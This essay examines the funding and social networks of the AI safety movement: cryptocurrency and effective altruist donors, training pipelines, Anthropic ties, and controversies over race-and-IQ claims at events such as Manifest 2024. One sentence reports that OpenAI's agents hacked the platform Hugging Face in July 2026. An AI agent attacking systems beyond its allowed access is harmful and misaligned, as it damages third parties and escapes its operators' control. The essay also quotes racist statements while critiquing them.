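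Tallinn does have a say in FLI's positions, as one of its five directors. An earlier version of the finances page named him as the only exception to the rule that donors do not influence those positions. The current version stresses that he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director. His change of priorities also shows how a donor might shape strategy. In November 2023 he said he had supported technical research for a decade, that it would not be ready in time, and that he would now concentrate on regulation and perhaps on hiring lobbyists. Potential allies can reasonably ask about his stake in Anthropic, but if it had governed FLI's policy, FLI would hardly have published its pause letter in 2023.

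Bankman-Fried probably gained the most, for a while. His donations supported his image as a man who got rich in order to give, and that image presumably helped his business, which depended on customers' trust. Many of his AI grants went to technical research, where he had little to influence.

### How much of the total came from cryptocurrency

Any estimate of cryptocurrency money in AI safety depends on when to count Buterin's gift and how to treat Tallinn's donations. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites total funding of about $40 million for 2019 and finds that it then grew by about $13 million a year on average. At that rate, AI safety would have received roughly $145 million in 2021 and 2022 combined.

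FTX supplied about $32 million of this. Two gifts to MIRI in 2021, $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Buterin, bring the sum to nearly $52 million, or a little over a third. Adding the most that Tallinn's main grant-making fund could have given to AI safety in those years raises the share to about half. If the gift to FLI also counts in full, at the roughly $390 million left after losses, the share exceeds 80%. (The *Overview* mentions another cryptocurrency donation to FLI, of $25 million, but FLI's tax filings have no room for it in any year.)

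For 2023, it is better to count FLI's spending than the gifts it received, because it had stopped receiving large new ones. Open Philanthropy gave AI safety about $46 million that year, Tallinn's fund gave about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA grant-maker, gave about $4 million. FLI spent $16 million. Cryptocurrency then accounts for about a sixth of the total if none of Tallinn's money came from cryptocurrency, and nearly half if all of his money did. These shares would be lower if the count excluded FLI's work on nuclear weapons and other hazards, or included the safety teams at AI companies, whose cost the *Overview* puts at around $32 million a year.

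AI safety still relied on cryptocurrency money after FTX, one source of it, collapsed. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute alone spent as much as Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in 2023.

### Cryptocurrency investors on the other side

Opponents of AI regulation also draw on the cryptocurrency industry. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large cryptocurrency investments, is a major donor to the industry's super PAC, Fairshake. It also backs Leading the Future, a super PAC set up in 2025 to oppose strict AI rules. Fortune (2025) reported that one of Leading the Future's two leaders is also Fairshake's spokesman. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* argues that AI companies have also copied the cryptocurrency industry's methods. It cites as an early sign an unsupported insinuation that one AI safety group was secretly passing money through another.

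The newsletter writer Molly White has counted more than $400 million in political contributions from cryptocurrency and AI companies and their executives in the 2026 election cycle. Her total covers both industries and more than one side of the AI debate, so it isn't directly comparable to FLI's budget. But if a potential ally refuses to work with AI safety groups because of where their money came from, the same objection applies to some of those groups' best-funded opponents.

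## Effective altruist funding, training and job placement

Effective altruism has supplied the AI safety field with both people and money. Its organisations advise students on careers, train them, pay for their first projects and support many of the groups that later hire them. Coefficient Giving funds work at each of these stages, and in 2025 it supplied about 70% of the field's philanthropic money. This gives it a lot of influence over who works in the field, but there is much less evidence that it tells those people what to conclude.

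### From a reading group to a job

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) begins with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds related online forums and decides to work on risks from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and only later notices that the community that influenced her choices is also shaping how companies, academics and officials think about AI. According to the paper, many real careers follow a similar path.

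80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, runs a job board that Coefficient Giving recommends to people who want to work for its grantees. BlueDot Impact, which teaches online courses, had trained more than 4,500 people when Coefficient published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Personal contact may matter more than the job board or the courses. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* who runs online programmes concluded from its collected career stories that people often needed direct encouragement, usually at a workshop or another in-person event.

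ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), another Coefficient grantee, is a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. It reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Most applicants presumably want that work already, so the figure reflects selection as much as teaching. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, also ran its own fellowship. The grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* total about $7.5 million for the classes of 2019 to 2022.

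People with their own projects could then apply to the Long-Term Future Fund. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 on average. Many organisations got their first funding from it. The fund is now closing, and its successor began with about $1 million.

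Likely employers after training include Redwood Research, METR, Epoch, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the think tank RAND, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams. Coefficient also funds several of them. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of its grants, lists almost $3 million for GovAI in February 2025. More recently, its grant-makers recommended over $70 million for Redwood over two years and $68 million for Epoch over three. One funder may therefore have paid for a researcher's course, fellowship and salary without employing her.

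### The Horizon fellowships

Some of this funding also helps place people in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support, pays people with technical knowledge to work temporarily in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the institute, some in offices working on AI legislation. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from regulating harms that AI already causes. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's links with leading AI companies.

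Horizon responds that it takes no positions on policy and that fellows work for the offices that host them. Scientific societies have also paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, because members' offices have few staff with technical training.

Unlike most scientific societies, Coefficient has also funded the outside experts whom a senator's office would call for a second opinion. It has supported RAND, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, all of which advise officials on AI. An aide who hears similar advice from a fellow and two of these think tanks could take it for independent agreement. She might be right, since people with the same funder can reach the same view separately, but she would need to know about the funding to judge.

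The reporting established and publicized a tie through money and people. Showing that the tie changed policy would require more specific evidence, such as a clause that a fellow got into a bill and that the legislator would otherwise have left out. The placements were, however, part of a deliberate strategy. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a decade in which wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This produced a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

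### How much money, from how few donors

Open Philanthropy's giving to AI grew slowly at first. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants from its public database, finds that the annual total rose by an average of about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, after adjusting for inflation. The growth was uneven, and a straight-line trend accounts for less than half of the variation between years.

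Recent commitments are much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

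Coefficient's grants database gives a somewhat different total. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, counts 226 public grants worth about $400 million for 2025 in the two Coefficient funds that cover AI. The totals most likely differ because Coefficient's own may leave out policy grants. Counts made soon after the grants can also be far too low. After a reader of Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) warned that the database might still be missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks, Jacco added a revised analysis.

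The bulletin's figures for other funders allow a rough estimate of how concentrated the field's funding is. Many of these figures are its author's best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passed it to another.

| Funder, in $ million | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | 35 | 30 |
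| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Smaller funders | about 29 | about 50 |
| Coefficient's share | about 72% | about 56% |

Small errors in the guesses would not change the overall finding much. If every funder except Coefficient had given 50% more in 2025, Coefficient's share would still have been 63%. Concentration can also be expressed as the number of equal-sized funders that would make the field equally concentrated, calculated by dividing one by the sum of the squared funder shares. That number is about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. Neither figure includes government funding or AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

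The expected fall in Coefficient's share would not necessarily make AI safety more independent. Much of that fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the other big funders have been in the field for a long time, so AI's recent prominence has so far brought in few new donors.

Coefficient acknowledged in 2025 that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, were "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and wrote that other donors could correct their blind spots. It also said that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. Coefficient depends heavily on Good Ventures, though less than it used to. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that over $200 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed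 to all causes in 2025 came from other donors.

### Anthropic's ties to the movement

Anthropic and effective altruism are linked by money, family and jobs. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn were major early investors in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, according to Justen. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy before joining the company, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive. Justen also sees the movement's influence in the choice of trustees for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps select Anthropic's board.

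AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), however, describes Dario Amodei as a reputed key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. He may have left the movement, but he also has a commercial reason to keep his distance, now that opponents use the label as an insult. His statements therefore establish little beyond what he calls himself, and they don't change ties such as an investor's stake or his sister's marriage.

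Some of the ties have loosened. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz and Tuna reportedly moved their shares, worth more than $500 million, into a separate non-profit in early 2025. That removes the most obvious personal motive to favor Anthropic, but the position is still awkward. Coefficient's main donors helped finance Anthropic, while Coefficient funds people who assess AI companies and propose rules for them. For instance, the chief scientist of Redwood, which Coefficient funds, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. This is no reason to doubt the findings, but because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, Redwood has an extra reason to be equally hard on Anthropic.

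Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump accuse AI safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Anthropic has replied that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, itself included. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who campaigns on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates do not raise the alarm in order to help the companies. But he did see a risk that many in the movement were "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them badly. His worry is more plausible than the accusation, because advocates who have friends and former colleagues at the companies, or may want to work there, could go easy on them without planning to.

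### Do the donors set the agenda?

A funder with over half the money could dictate what a field says. To show that this one does, a critic would need evidence such as:

- a grant agreement that gives the funder a say over a group's conclusions or public positions;
- a group that changed its position soon after a grant, with no new facts or arguments to explain the change;
- a grant that the funder ended because the recipient disagreed with it.

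Agreement between funder and recipient is much weaker evidence, because it also arises when a funder picks people who already share its views.

The ideas behind AI safety came before most of the field's funding. Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI for over a decade when Karnofsky sharply criticized his institute in 2012. Open Philanthropy made AI a formal funding focus only in 2016, after people in the field had begun to persuade Karnofsky and others to take the danger more seriously.

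Coefficient has since gained considerable influence over which ideas grow. It says part of its job is to help create organisations that it thinks should exist but don't. It recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for a new organisation called Resolution, where Geoffrey Irving will lead alignment research. It also approved $10 million towards an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it.

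Donors also publicize what they want to fund. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, and an Open Philanthropy newsletter linked to one grant-maker's list of projects he wished more people would take up. Applicants can write proposals to match. This is not secret or improper, and nobody has to change a conclusion. But researchers who would rather study something else may find that few other funders can pay for it.

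The clearest example of a donor's preferences shaping the field is the lack of funding for some conservative groups. In 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged that Good Ventures may be the wrong funder for certain conservative groups, even where their work on AI policy could be useful and influential. It encouraged other donors to fund them, and argued that right-of-centre groups do better with recognisably right-of-centre funders. That may well be true, but it also means that the field's largest source of money is poorly placed to pay for one half of a broad coalition, and that conservative groups with no other backer may never start.

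Some recipients openly disagree with their funder. Open Philanthropy has named as a grantee Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, who argues that AI is a "normal" technology comparable to electricity rather than an impending superintelligence. He debated the pace of AI progress in *Asterisk* magazine with Ajeya Cotra, one of Open Philanthropy's senior advisers. Justen's guide describes Coefficient's entanglements with Anthropic, although his employer takes Coefficient's money. MIRI has received $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, yet people around Yudkowsky still disagree with the funder's circle about Anthropic.

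These cases show that the funder tolerates some dissent. They are less informative about a small non-profit that gets most of its budget from Coefficient, because its staff may lose their jobs if a grant ends, while a professor keeps his post. The grantees who want a variety of donors seem to understand this. None of the evidence meets the tests for control, but private grant agreements and unwritten caution would be hard to detect from outside.

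Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation of the agreement that doesn't require a controlling donor. They studied four parts of the field: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. They treated these as parts of an epistemic culture, meaning the practices through which a group produces what it accepts as knowledge. They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one, and that its recruiting and research reinforce each other. A student who learns about AI from the forums also learns which questions the community considers important, and a prize can then pay her to work on them. When she later applies for a grant, the funder may not need to tell her what to study.

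The paper is critical of the result, arguing that the community fuses moral convictions with claims of fact. It says the community's claims gain influence over how governments respond to AI as members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so outsiders need to understand its culture to judge those claims.

The study is better at describing this culture than at showing how unusual it is. It deliberately does not examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so it cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields, which also have their own conferences, prizes and favourite books. It was published in April 2024, before Coefficient's spending multiplied. It also depicts one coherent community, although members agree more about the danger than about strategy. Justen describes "open wounds" between Yudkowsky's circle and Open Philanthropy's,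 two groups that the study would place in the same culture.

A potential ally may not care which explanation is right. Merve Hickok heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI. She blames the large sums going to opposing camps for polarising the field. She says policymakers now treat AI safety as something either to embrace or to oppose, when the effects of AI on civil rights need more of their attention.

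### The movement's own account

By November 2026, effective altruists were explaining themselves to a much larger audience. The Trump adviser David Sacks had called them part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and the press was paying attention. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that it could explain them better. He saw the scrutiny as a chance for the movement to be more open. He also said it was growing again after the damage from FTX's collapse, citing attendance at its New York conference that October.

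Effective altruists reject the idea that their movement is a single organisation with a plan. Robinson's centre supports the movement without directing it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that effective altruism has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". He also said that the movement was now large enough to affect the world and that people were noticing. A looser structure makes central control less likely, but it does less to answer worries about funding, because a movement without a leader can still have a dominant donor.

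Robinson also called it false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health and development had for many years received much more money than AI. The surveys support him on members' priorities, and Coefficient is increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare as well. But the funding gap may not last, because Coefficient expects to commit about as much to AI safety in 2026 as it directed to all its causes combined in 2025.

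## Links to people who make claims about race and intelligence

Some people in or near AI safety communities have claimed that racial groups differ in intelligence for genetic reasons, or given a platform to others who claim it. Believers often call the idea "human biodiversity", or HBD. One of the field's founders asserted a racial difference in intelligence in an email he wrote as a student. In the other cases, AI safety researchers mostly shared a website or a conference programme with people who held such views. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further in their TESCREAL thesis and argue that the field's ideas trace back to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

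### The scientific objections

Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* calls "human biodiversity" a euphemism for scientific racism and describes the beliefs behind it as pseudoscientific. Average IQ scores differ between some groups in some countries, and the dispute is about why. Hereditarians, who think genes are part of the reason, point out that genes explain much of the difference between individuals, but this doesn't show that genes explain differences between groups. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the example of a handful of varied seed, half sown in rich soil and half in poor. The plants within each plot differ because of their genes, but the difference between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

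Environments can also shift average scores substantially. In many countries, IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change to explain. Racial categories also fit human genetics badly, since most genetic variation occurs within populations. Genetic predictors of educational success lose much of their accuracy outside the mostly European samples they come from, so nobody can use them to rank populations. The usual evidence therefore gives no good reason to think that genes contribute to group differences, though none of this proves that they contribute nothing.

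### Bostrom's email

In 1996 Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and that he thought this was true. The wording appears in *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. Bostrom explained that he meant a lower average IQ, said he might be wrong about the facts and denied disliking black people. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most listeners would hear the sentence. He praised such bluntness but warned the list that it would work badly on outsiders.

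Torres found the email in 2022 and described the discovery in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. After hearing that someone was searching the archive, Bostrom made the email public himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting, said he had apologised within a day of sending it and denied that it represented his views "then or now". He attributed some disparities in cognitive capacity to unequal access to schooling, nutrition and health care. He said he had no expertise or particular interest in whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, and left that question to others.

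The denial is hard to reconcile with the email, which plainly said he believed the sentence. Critics also noticed that he rejected the email without saying what he now thought about group differences. A commenter in the EA Forum thread *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* thought the apology read like damage control and suspected that he still held the view to some degree. Habiba Banu, in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* (2023), wrote that she found debates about race and IQ exceptionally hard and would stay out of long arguments on the subject. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words outright.

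In January, an Oxford spokesperson told Cherwell that the university condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed, and the philosophy faculty rejected both the views and the language. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a black student, said it felt as if the department was protecting Bostrom more than its black students. Oxford investigated, and in August the investigators told Bostrom that they did not consider him a racist or think he held racist views, and that they believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom added an abridged quotation of their conclusions beneath the apology, but it includes little of their reasoning.

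This is the most direct tie, because Bostrom made the statement himself and later wrote *Superintelligence*, the book that drew many people into AI safety. The consequences of the scandal are less clear. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* records that he remained a professor at Oxford until 2024, when his Future of Humanity Institute closed. The institute attributed its closure to a freeze on hiring and fundraising that the philosophy faculty imposed in 2020, more than two years before the email surfaced. The institute was already in trouble by then, though the scandal is unlikely to have helped.

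### Neoreactionaries on early LessWrong

Neoreaction was a movement of right-wing bloggers who followed the software developer Curtis Yarvin, then writing as Mencius Moldbug. *Geeks for Monarchy* (Finley, 2013) explains that they believed democracy had done more harm than good. They wanted to return to older forms of rule and old-fashioned gender roles. In *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that the movement sometimes "flirted with racism or theocracy". Some members adopted the alt-right label in 2016.

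Michael Anissimov, a former employee of Yudkowsky's institute, connected neoreaction to AI safety. He did paid publicity work for the institute, and he and some friends later set up a neoreactionary site called More Right, a play on LessWrong. Yudkowsky disowned the site in 2013, saying that it was not an offshoot of LessWrong and that his community explicitly favoured the Enlightenment, which neoreactionaries wanted to undo.

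Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* claims that people who have written about Yudkowsky "intersect with neoreaction somewhat heavily". Few respondents to LessWrong's surveys identified with the movement. In *2014 Survey Results*, 29 of 1,503 respondents (1.9%) called themselves neoreactionary, and 40 of 1,636 (2.4%) had called themselves reactionary the year before. Both the claim and the surveys could be accurate. If a movement has 60 active bloggers and half of them read LessWrong, it will look like a LessWrong movement to anyone who studies the bloggers, even though LessWrong's other readers hardly ever meet one of them.

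In the same survey, readers also rated their agreement with "human biodiversity" from 1 to 5. The average of 1,321 answers was 2.93, just below the midpoint, and at least a quarter of those who answered chose 4 or 5. Some may have taken the term literally, but most probably didn't, because people who agreed with it were noticeably less favourable to feminism, social justice and immigration. Sympathy for the idea therefore reached well beyond the few neoreactionaries.

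The survey also asked about the mission of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, which readers rated at 3.90 on average. If people concerned about AI also tended to believe in racial differences, the two ratings should rise together. The published list includes correlations as small as about 0.1 and shows that support for MIRI correlated with belief in life extension, cryonics and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. It has no entry for MIRI's mission and human biodiversity, so any connection between them was very weak. These figures are twelve years old and come from volunteers, only 12 of whom were black.

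### The Slate Star Codex dispute

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under his first and middle names, ran Slate Star Codex, a blog many rationalists read, and published a long rebuttal of neoreaction on it in 2013. He took the blog down in June 2020, saying that a New York Times reporter intended to print his full name. In January 2021 he disclosed the name himself and started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten. He has also written about AI risk for years and helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI.

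The Times published Cade Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", that February. It reported that Alexander had aligned himself in one post with Charles Murray, a co-author of the 1994 book *The Bell Curve*, which proposed a link between race and IQ. It added that in another post Alexander had noted Murray's belief that black people are genetically less intelligent than white people.

Alexander replied that the first post had agreed with Murray about poverty and had nothing to do with race. He said the article implied an agreement he had never expressed by joining that post to a remark about Murray's racial views. *Against the Guardian’s hit piece on Manifest*, a 2024 blog post, calls the Times article a dishonest smear. Alexander was right on the narrow point, since agreeing with someone about poverty doesn't commit anyone to his other opinions. His reply did not settle what he thought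 about race and intelligence, and readers still disagree about that. As evidence of a tie, the Times article showed that Alexander discussed such ideas and that people who held them read his blog.

### Manifest 2024

Manifest is a festival about prediction markets whose organisers came from Manifold, a company that runs such a market. In June 2024, about 600 people attended it at Lighthaven, Lightcone's Berkeley venue. Austin Chen, Manifold's co-founder, invited roughly 40 of the 60 or so special guests. His account, *Why so many racists at Manifest?* (2024), lists the 57 speakers featured on the festival's website.

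A speaker had already withdrawn from the 2023 festival because Chen had invited Richard Hanania, a right-wing political writer who had published white nationalist articles under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Chen replied in Manifold's *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (2023) that Hanania had promoted prediction markets, worked with Manifold on a forecasting tournament and publicly denounced his old views. He added that people who disagree should be able to meet, and that the speaker would do more for their own views by coming than by staying away.

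A week after the 2024 festival, the Guardian published a report by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston, stating in the headline that Sam Bankman-Fried had funded a group with racist ties. The report covered both the FTX estate's claim against Lightcone and objections to several speakers. The table lists objections to five of these speakers, with the replies.

| Speaker | Objection | Reply | Occupation |
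|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Hanania | White nationalist articles; later posts on race and crime | He has renounced the early articles | Political writer |
| Razib Khan | Wrote for a magazine of the old nationalist right and sent a letter to VDare, a white nationalist site | The report attacked where he published, not what he wrote | Genetics blogger |
| Jonathan Anomaly | Wrote a paper called "Defending Eugenics" | He means voluntary choices by parents | Philosopher |
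| Brian Chau | Posts on race and gender, including a false claim about George Floyd | The error is no evidence of racism | Head of a group that wants faster AI development |
| Steve Hsu | Protesters accused him of promoting scientific racism | The report named nothing that he had done wrong | Physicist |

Most of these replies come from *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), an attendee's essay in Quillette. The reply about Hsu comes from *Against the Guardian's hit piece on Manifest*. The replies vary in quality. The Quillette essay defends Chau, who had called Floyd a domestic abuser, by saying that Floyd was in fact convicted of aggravated robbery, which concedes that Chau's claim was false.

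The report also made factual errors. It called Manifund a prediction market run by Manifold, but Manifund is an independent grant-making programme. Habryka listed four more errors. He disputed the claim, taken from the FTX estate's court filing, that FTX's money had bought the venue, and he denied being the registered agent of the company that owns it. He also said the company's sole member was the Center for Applied Rationality, not Lightcone, and that he had never received the request for comment that the reporters said he had ignored. According to Quillette, corrections took nearly two days. None of the errors affected the list of speakers.

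### What attendees saw

The most detailed complaint is *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024), a pseudonymous attendee's account of Manifest and two related events, one of them LessOnline, a gathering for LessWrong's readers and bloggers. The attendee mostly had a great time and found the Guardian's article flawed, but agreed that the organisers had given a platform to many problematic people. The attendee counted eight special guests at LessOnline and Manifest as supporters of eugenics or HBD, leaving out Alexander and Hsu, who the attendee thought seemed sympathetic to some such beliefs.

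Those guests drew others, including, by the attendee's account, people who tested new acquaintances with remarks about "demographics" to see how receptive they were to talk about race. Yarvin did not attend Manifest but held a party for its attendees at his house. Nearly everyone the attendee calls "vaguely racist" went, along with people who were probably just curious. The attendee later regretted using a speaker's remarks about the Holocaust as an example and said the speaker was not an antisemite. The account is one person's impression, and the label "vaguely racist" covers supporters of embryo screening as well as people who make claims about race.

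Chen said he stood behind every speaker he had invited, though he found some of what Hanania had written on Twitter distasteful. He argued that having something to add mattered more than having a spotless record, and that prediction markets need people who disagree. He had also worried beforehand about an "evaporative cooling effect", in which too many provocative guests lead reasonable people to stay away. To counter this, he invited others who were "warm, kind and gracious", and he thought he could have invited more of them.

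At least one person, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, had stayed away for that reason. He replied that he would normally love such an event but did not want to help "balance out" people like Hanania. He first cited an essay that he thought ranked pronouns as worse than genocide, but withdrew the example when others showed him that Hanania calls such priorities deranged in it. He stood by his other example, a tweet that he read as calling black people animals. Hanania told another commenter that he had meant criminals and those who excuse them, and that he knew how the tweet looked.

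The forecaster's absence is better evidence of harm than anything in the Guardian's report, because he gave his reason himself and did not object to the festival's subject. In the LessWrong thread *Guardian article covering Lightcone Infrastructure*, one reader gave the lack of a stronger policy against racists as one reason for not going. Another said they were leaving the site and advised people of colour to run. These were losses to the community itself. No union or legislator is on record as having refused an AI safety proposal because of Manifest.

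Some of the festival's defenders thought that any rule against controversial guests would exclude everyone, since every belief puts somebody off. A critic on the EA Forum replied that controversy wasn't the problem. A talk on nuclear power may annoy an opponent, but a claim that some races are less intelligent is about people in the room and casts doubt on whether they belong there. The distinction is good, but it doesn't settle how to treat a guest who holds such a view and has come to talk about something else.

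### Who worked on AI safety

None of the five speakers in the table worked on AI safety, and Chau campaigned against it. He was there to debate Holly Elmore, who wants to pause AI development. The same list of speakers included Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Katja Grace, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who did work on AI safety. They had accepted Chen's invitation and had not chosen the other guests.

Lightcone's part is harder to judge. It rented its venue to Manifest and made money on the event. Habryka said he would rent to nearly anyone who paid enough, including teams from AI companies whose work he condemns more than almost anything else. But he also thought Manifest had been great overall and would have subsidised it. For LessOnline, which Lightcone ran itself, an organiser said in *Guardian article covering Lightcone Infrastructure* that "actual racism" in someone's blogging would have kept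 that person off the list of favoured blogs. Lightcone was evidently able to apply a stricter standard but chose not to for an outside event.

Manifest returned to Lighthaven in June 2025. A few days later the Berkeley Genomics Project held the Reproductive Frontiers Summit there, a meeting on technologies such as embryo selection, in which parents who use IVF choose among embryos by their genes. One of its organisers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had been a researcher at MIRI. MIRI's interest in the subject is related to alignment, which Yudkowsky has argued people with enhanced intelligence might be able to solve. This links AI safety to human genetics, but it concerns differences between individuals and requires no belief about races.

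### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres would not separate the two so quickly. They set out their argument in 2024 in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, named after an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. It runs roughly as follows:

1. From the late nineteenth century, first-wave eugenicists tried to improve the human stock through breeding. They encouraged people they judged fit to have children and tried to stop others, often by forced sterilisation. They ranked people by supposed intelligence, and their rankings followed race, class and disability.
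2. Transhumanism came out of this movement. Julian Huxley, a leading British eugenicist, popularised the word in the 1950s for humanity's effort to transcend itself. A second wave of eugenics later proposed to use genetic engineering and other technologies instead of breeding.
3. The other six ideologies grew out of modern transhumanism or merged with it. They share members, donors and a high regard for IQ and rationality.
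4. People from this bundle started and financed the race to build AGI. They expect it to bring either utopia or extinction.
5. AGI projects therefore carry eugenic ideals forward, and they harm the same groups that eugenicists held in contempt.

Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers should stop trying to build a machine that does everything and instead make systems for limited, well-defined tasks, which others can test.

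The history in the first two steps is mostly accurate. The fourth step is also well supported, at least for DeepMind, whose founders met their first major investor through Yudkowsky. *Whose Safety?* also relays the argument's claim that the threat of apocalypse made these people want to build AGI first rather than deterring them. This fits the companies better than it fits MIRI, which now wants nobody to build AGI.

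The third step is the hardest to establish, because shared membership does not show that eugenic values persisted. Critics point to Bostrom's early work on existential risk. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that they regard his concern about "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, as eugenicist. The idea did survive in his 2002 paper on threats to humanity, but as a minor item on a long list. In the same passage, he noted that IQ scores had in fact been rising, and he did not treat the danger as pressing.

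### Replies and answers

The simplest reply, which is correct, is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. If a sufficiently capable machine would escape human control, it would do so regardless of what Huxley believed in 1957. The history therefore cannot show that AI poses no catastrophic danger.

Gebru and Torres can answer that they are criticising values, and that values have a history. *Whose Safety?* develops this point by arguing that the field counts a harm as catastrophic only when it threatens everyone, which excludes harms to black people. It connects this to the neglect of race in AI safety research. Another, less sinister explanation for the neglect is that people who study one kind of disaster seldom write about other problems. But even if this explanation is right, a potential partner from a civil rights group has little reason to think the field cares about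 her members.

An essay in Quillette objects instead that the bundle joins people who oppose one another. Most rationalists fear that AI will kill everyone, while effective accelerationists such as Marc Andreessen want to develop it as fast as possible. The essay compares grouping them together to merging logical positivism, Austrian economics and psychoanalysis because all three were popular in Vienna. The critics reply that the two sides are closely related despite their disagreement, because both think a superhuman machine is possible and expect it to decide humanity's future, and both take attention away from what existing systems do to people.

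The answer is fair as intellectual history, but it is a poor guide to choosing allies. Someone who wants to outlaw the training of powerful models and someone who wants to speed it up will vote differently on nearly every AI bill. A legislator who shunned both because they come from the same mailing list would ignore the one difference that matters to her vote.

The last dispute is over the word "eugenics". Anomaly uses it for choices such as screening embryos, and Quillette defends him by saying this has little in common with forced sterilisation. Bostrom says he does not support eugenics as people commonly understand it, but favours wide parental choice, including some genetic enhancement. *Against the Guardian’s hit piece on Manifest* says there is nothing objectionable about editing genes to make people better off, and claims without a source that most philosophers agree.

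Critics reply that choices can be legally free and still follow social pressure. If enough parents select against a disability, those who decline may lose sympathy and public support, and if only the rich can pay, the technology will widen existing inequalities. These are serious worries about how a society uses embryo selection, but a couple who screen for a fatal disease are not continuing the work of the sterilisation boards.

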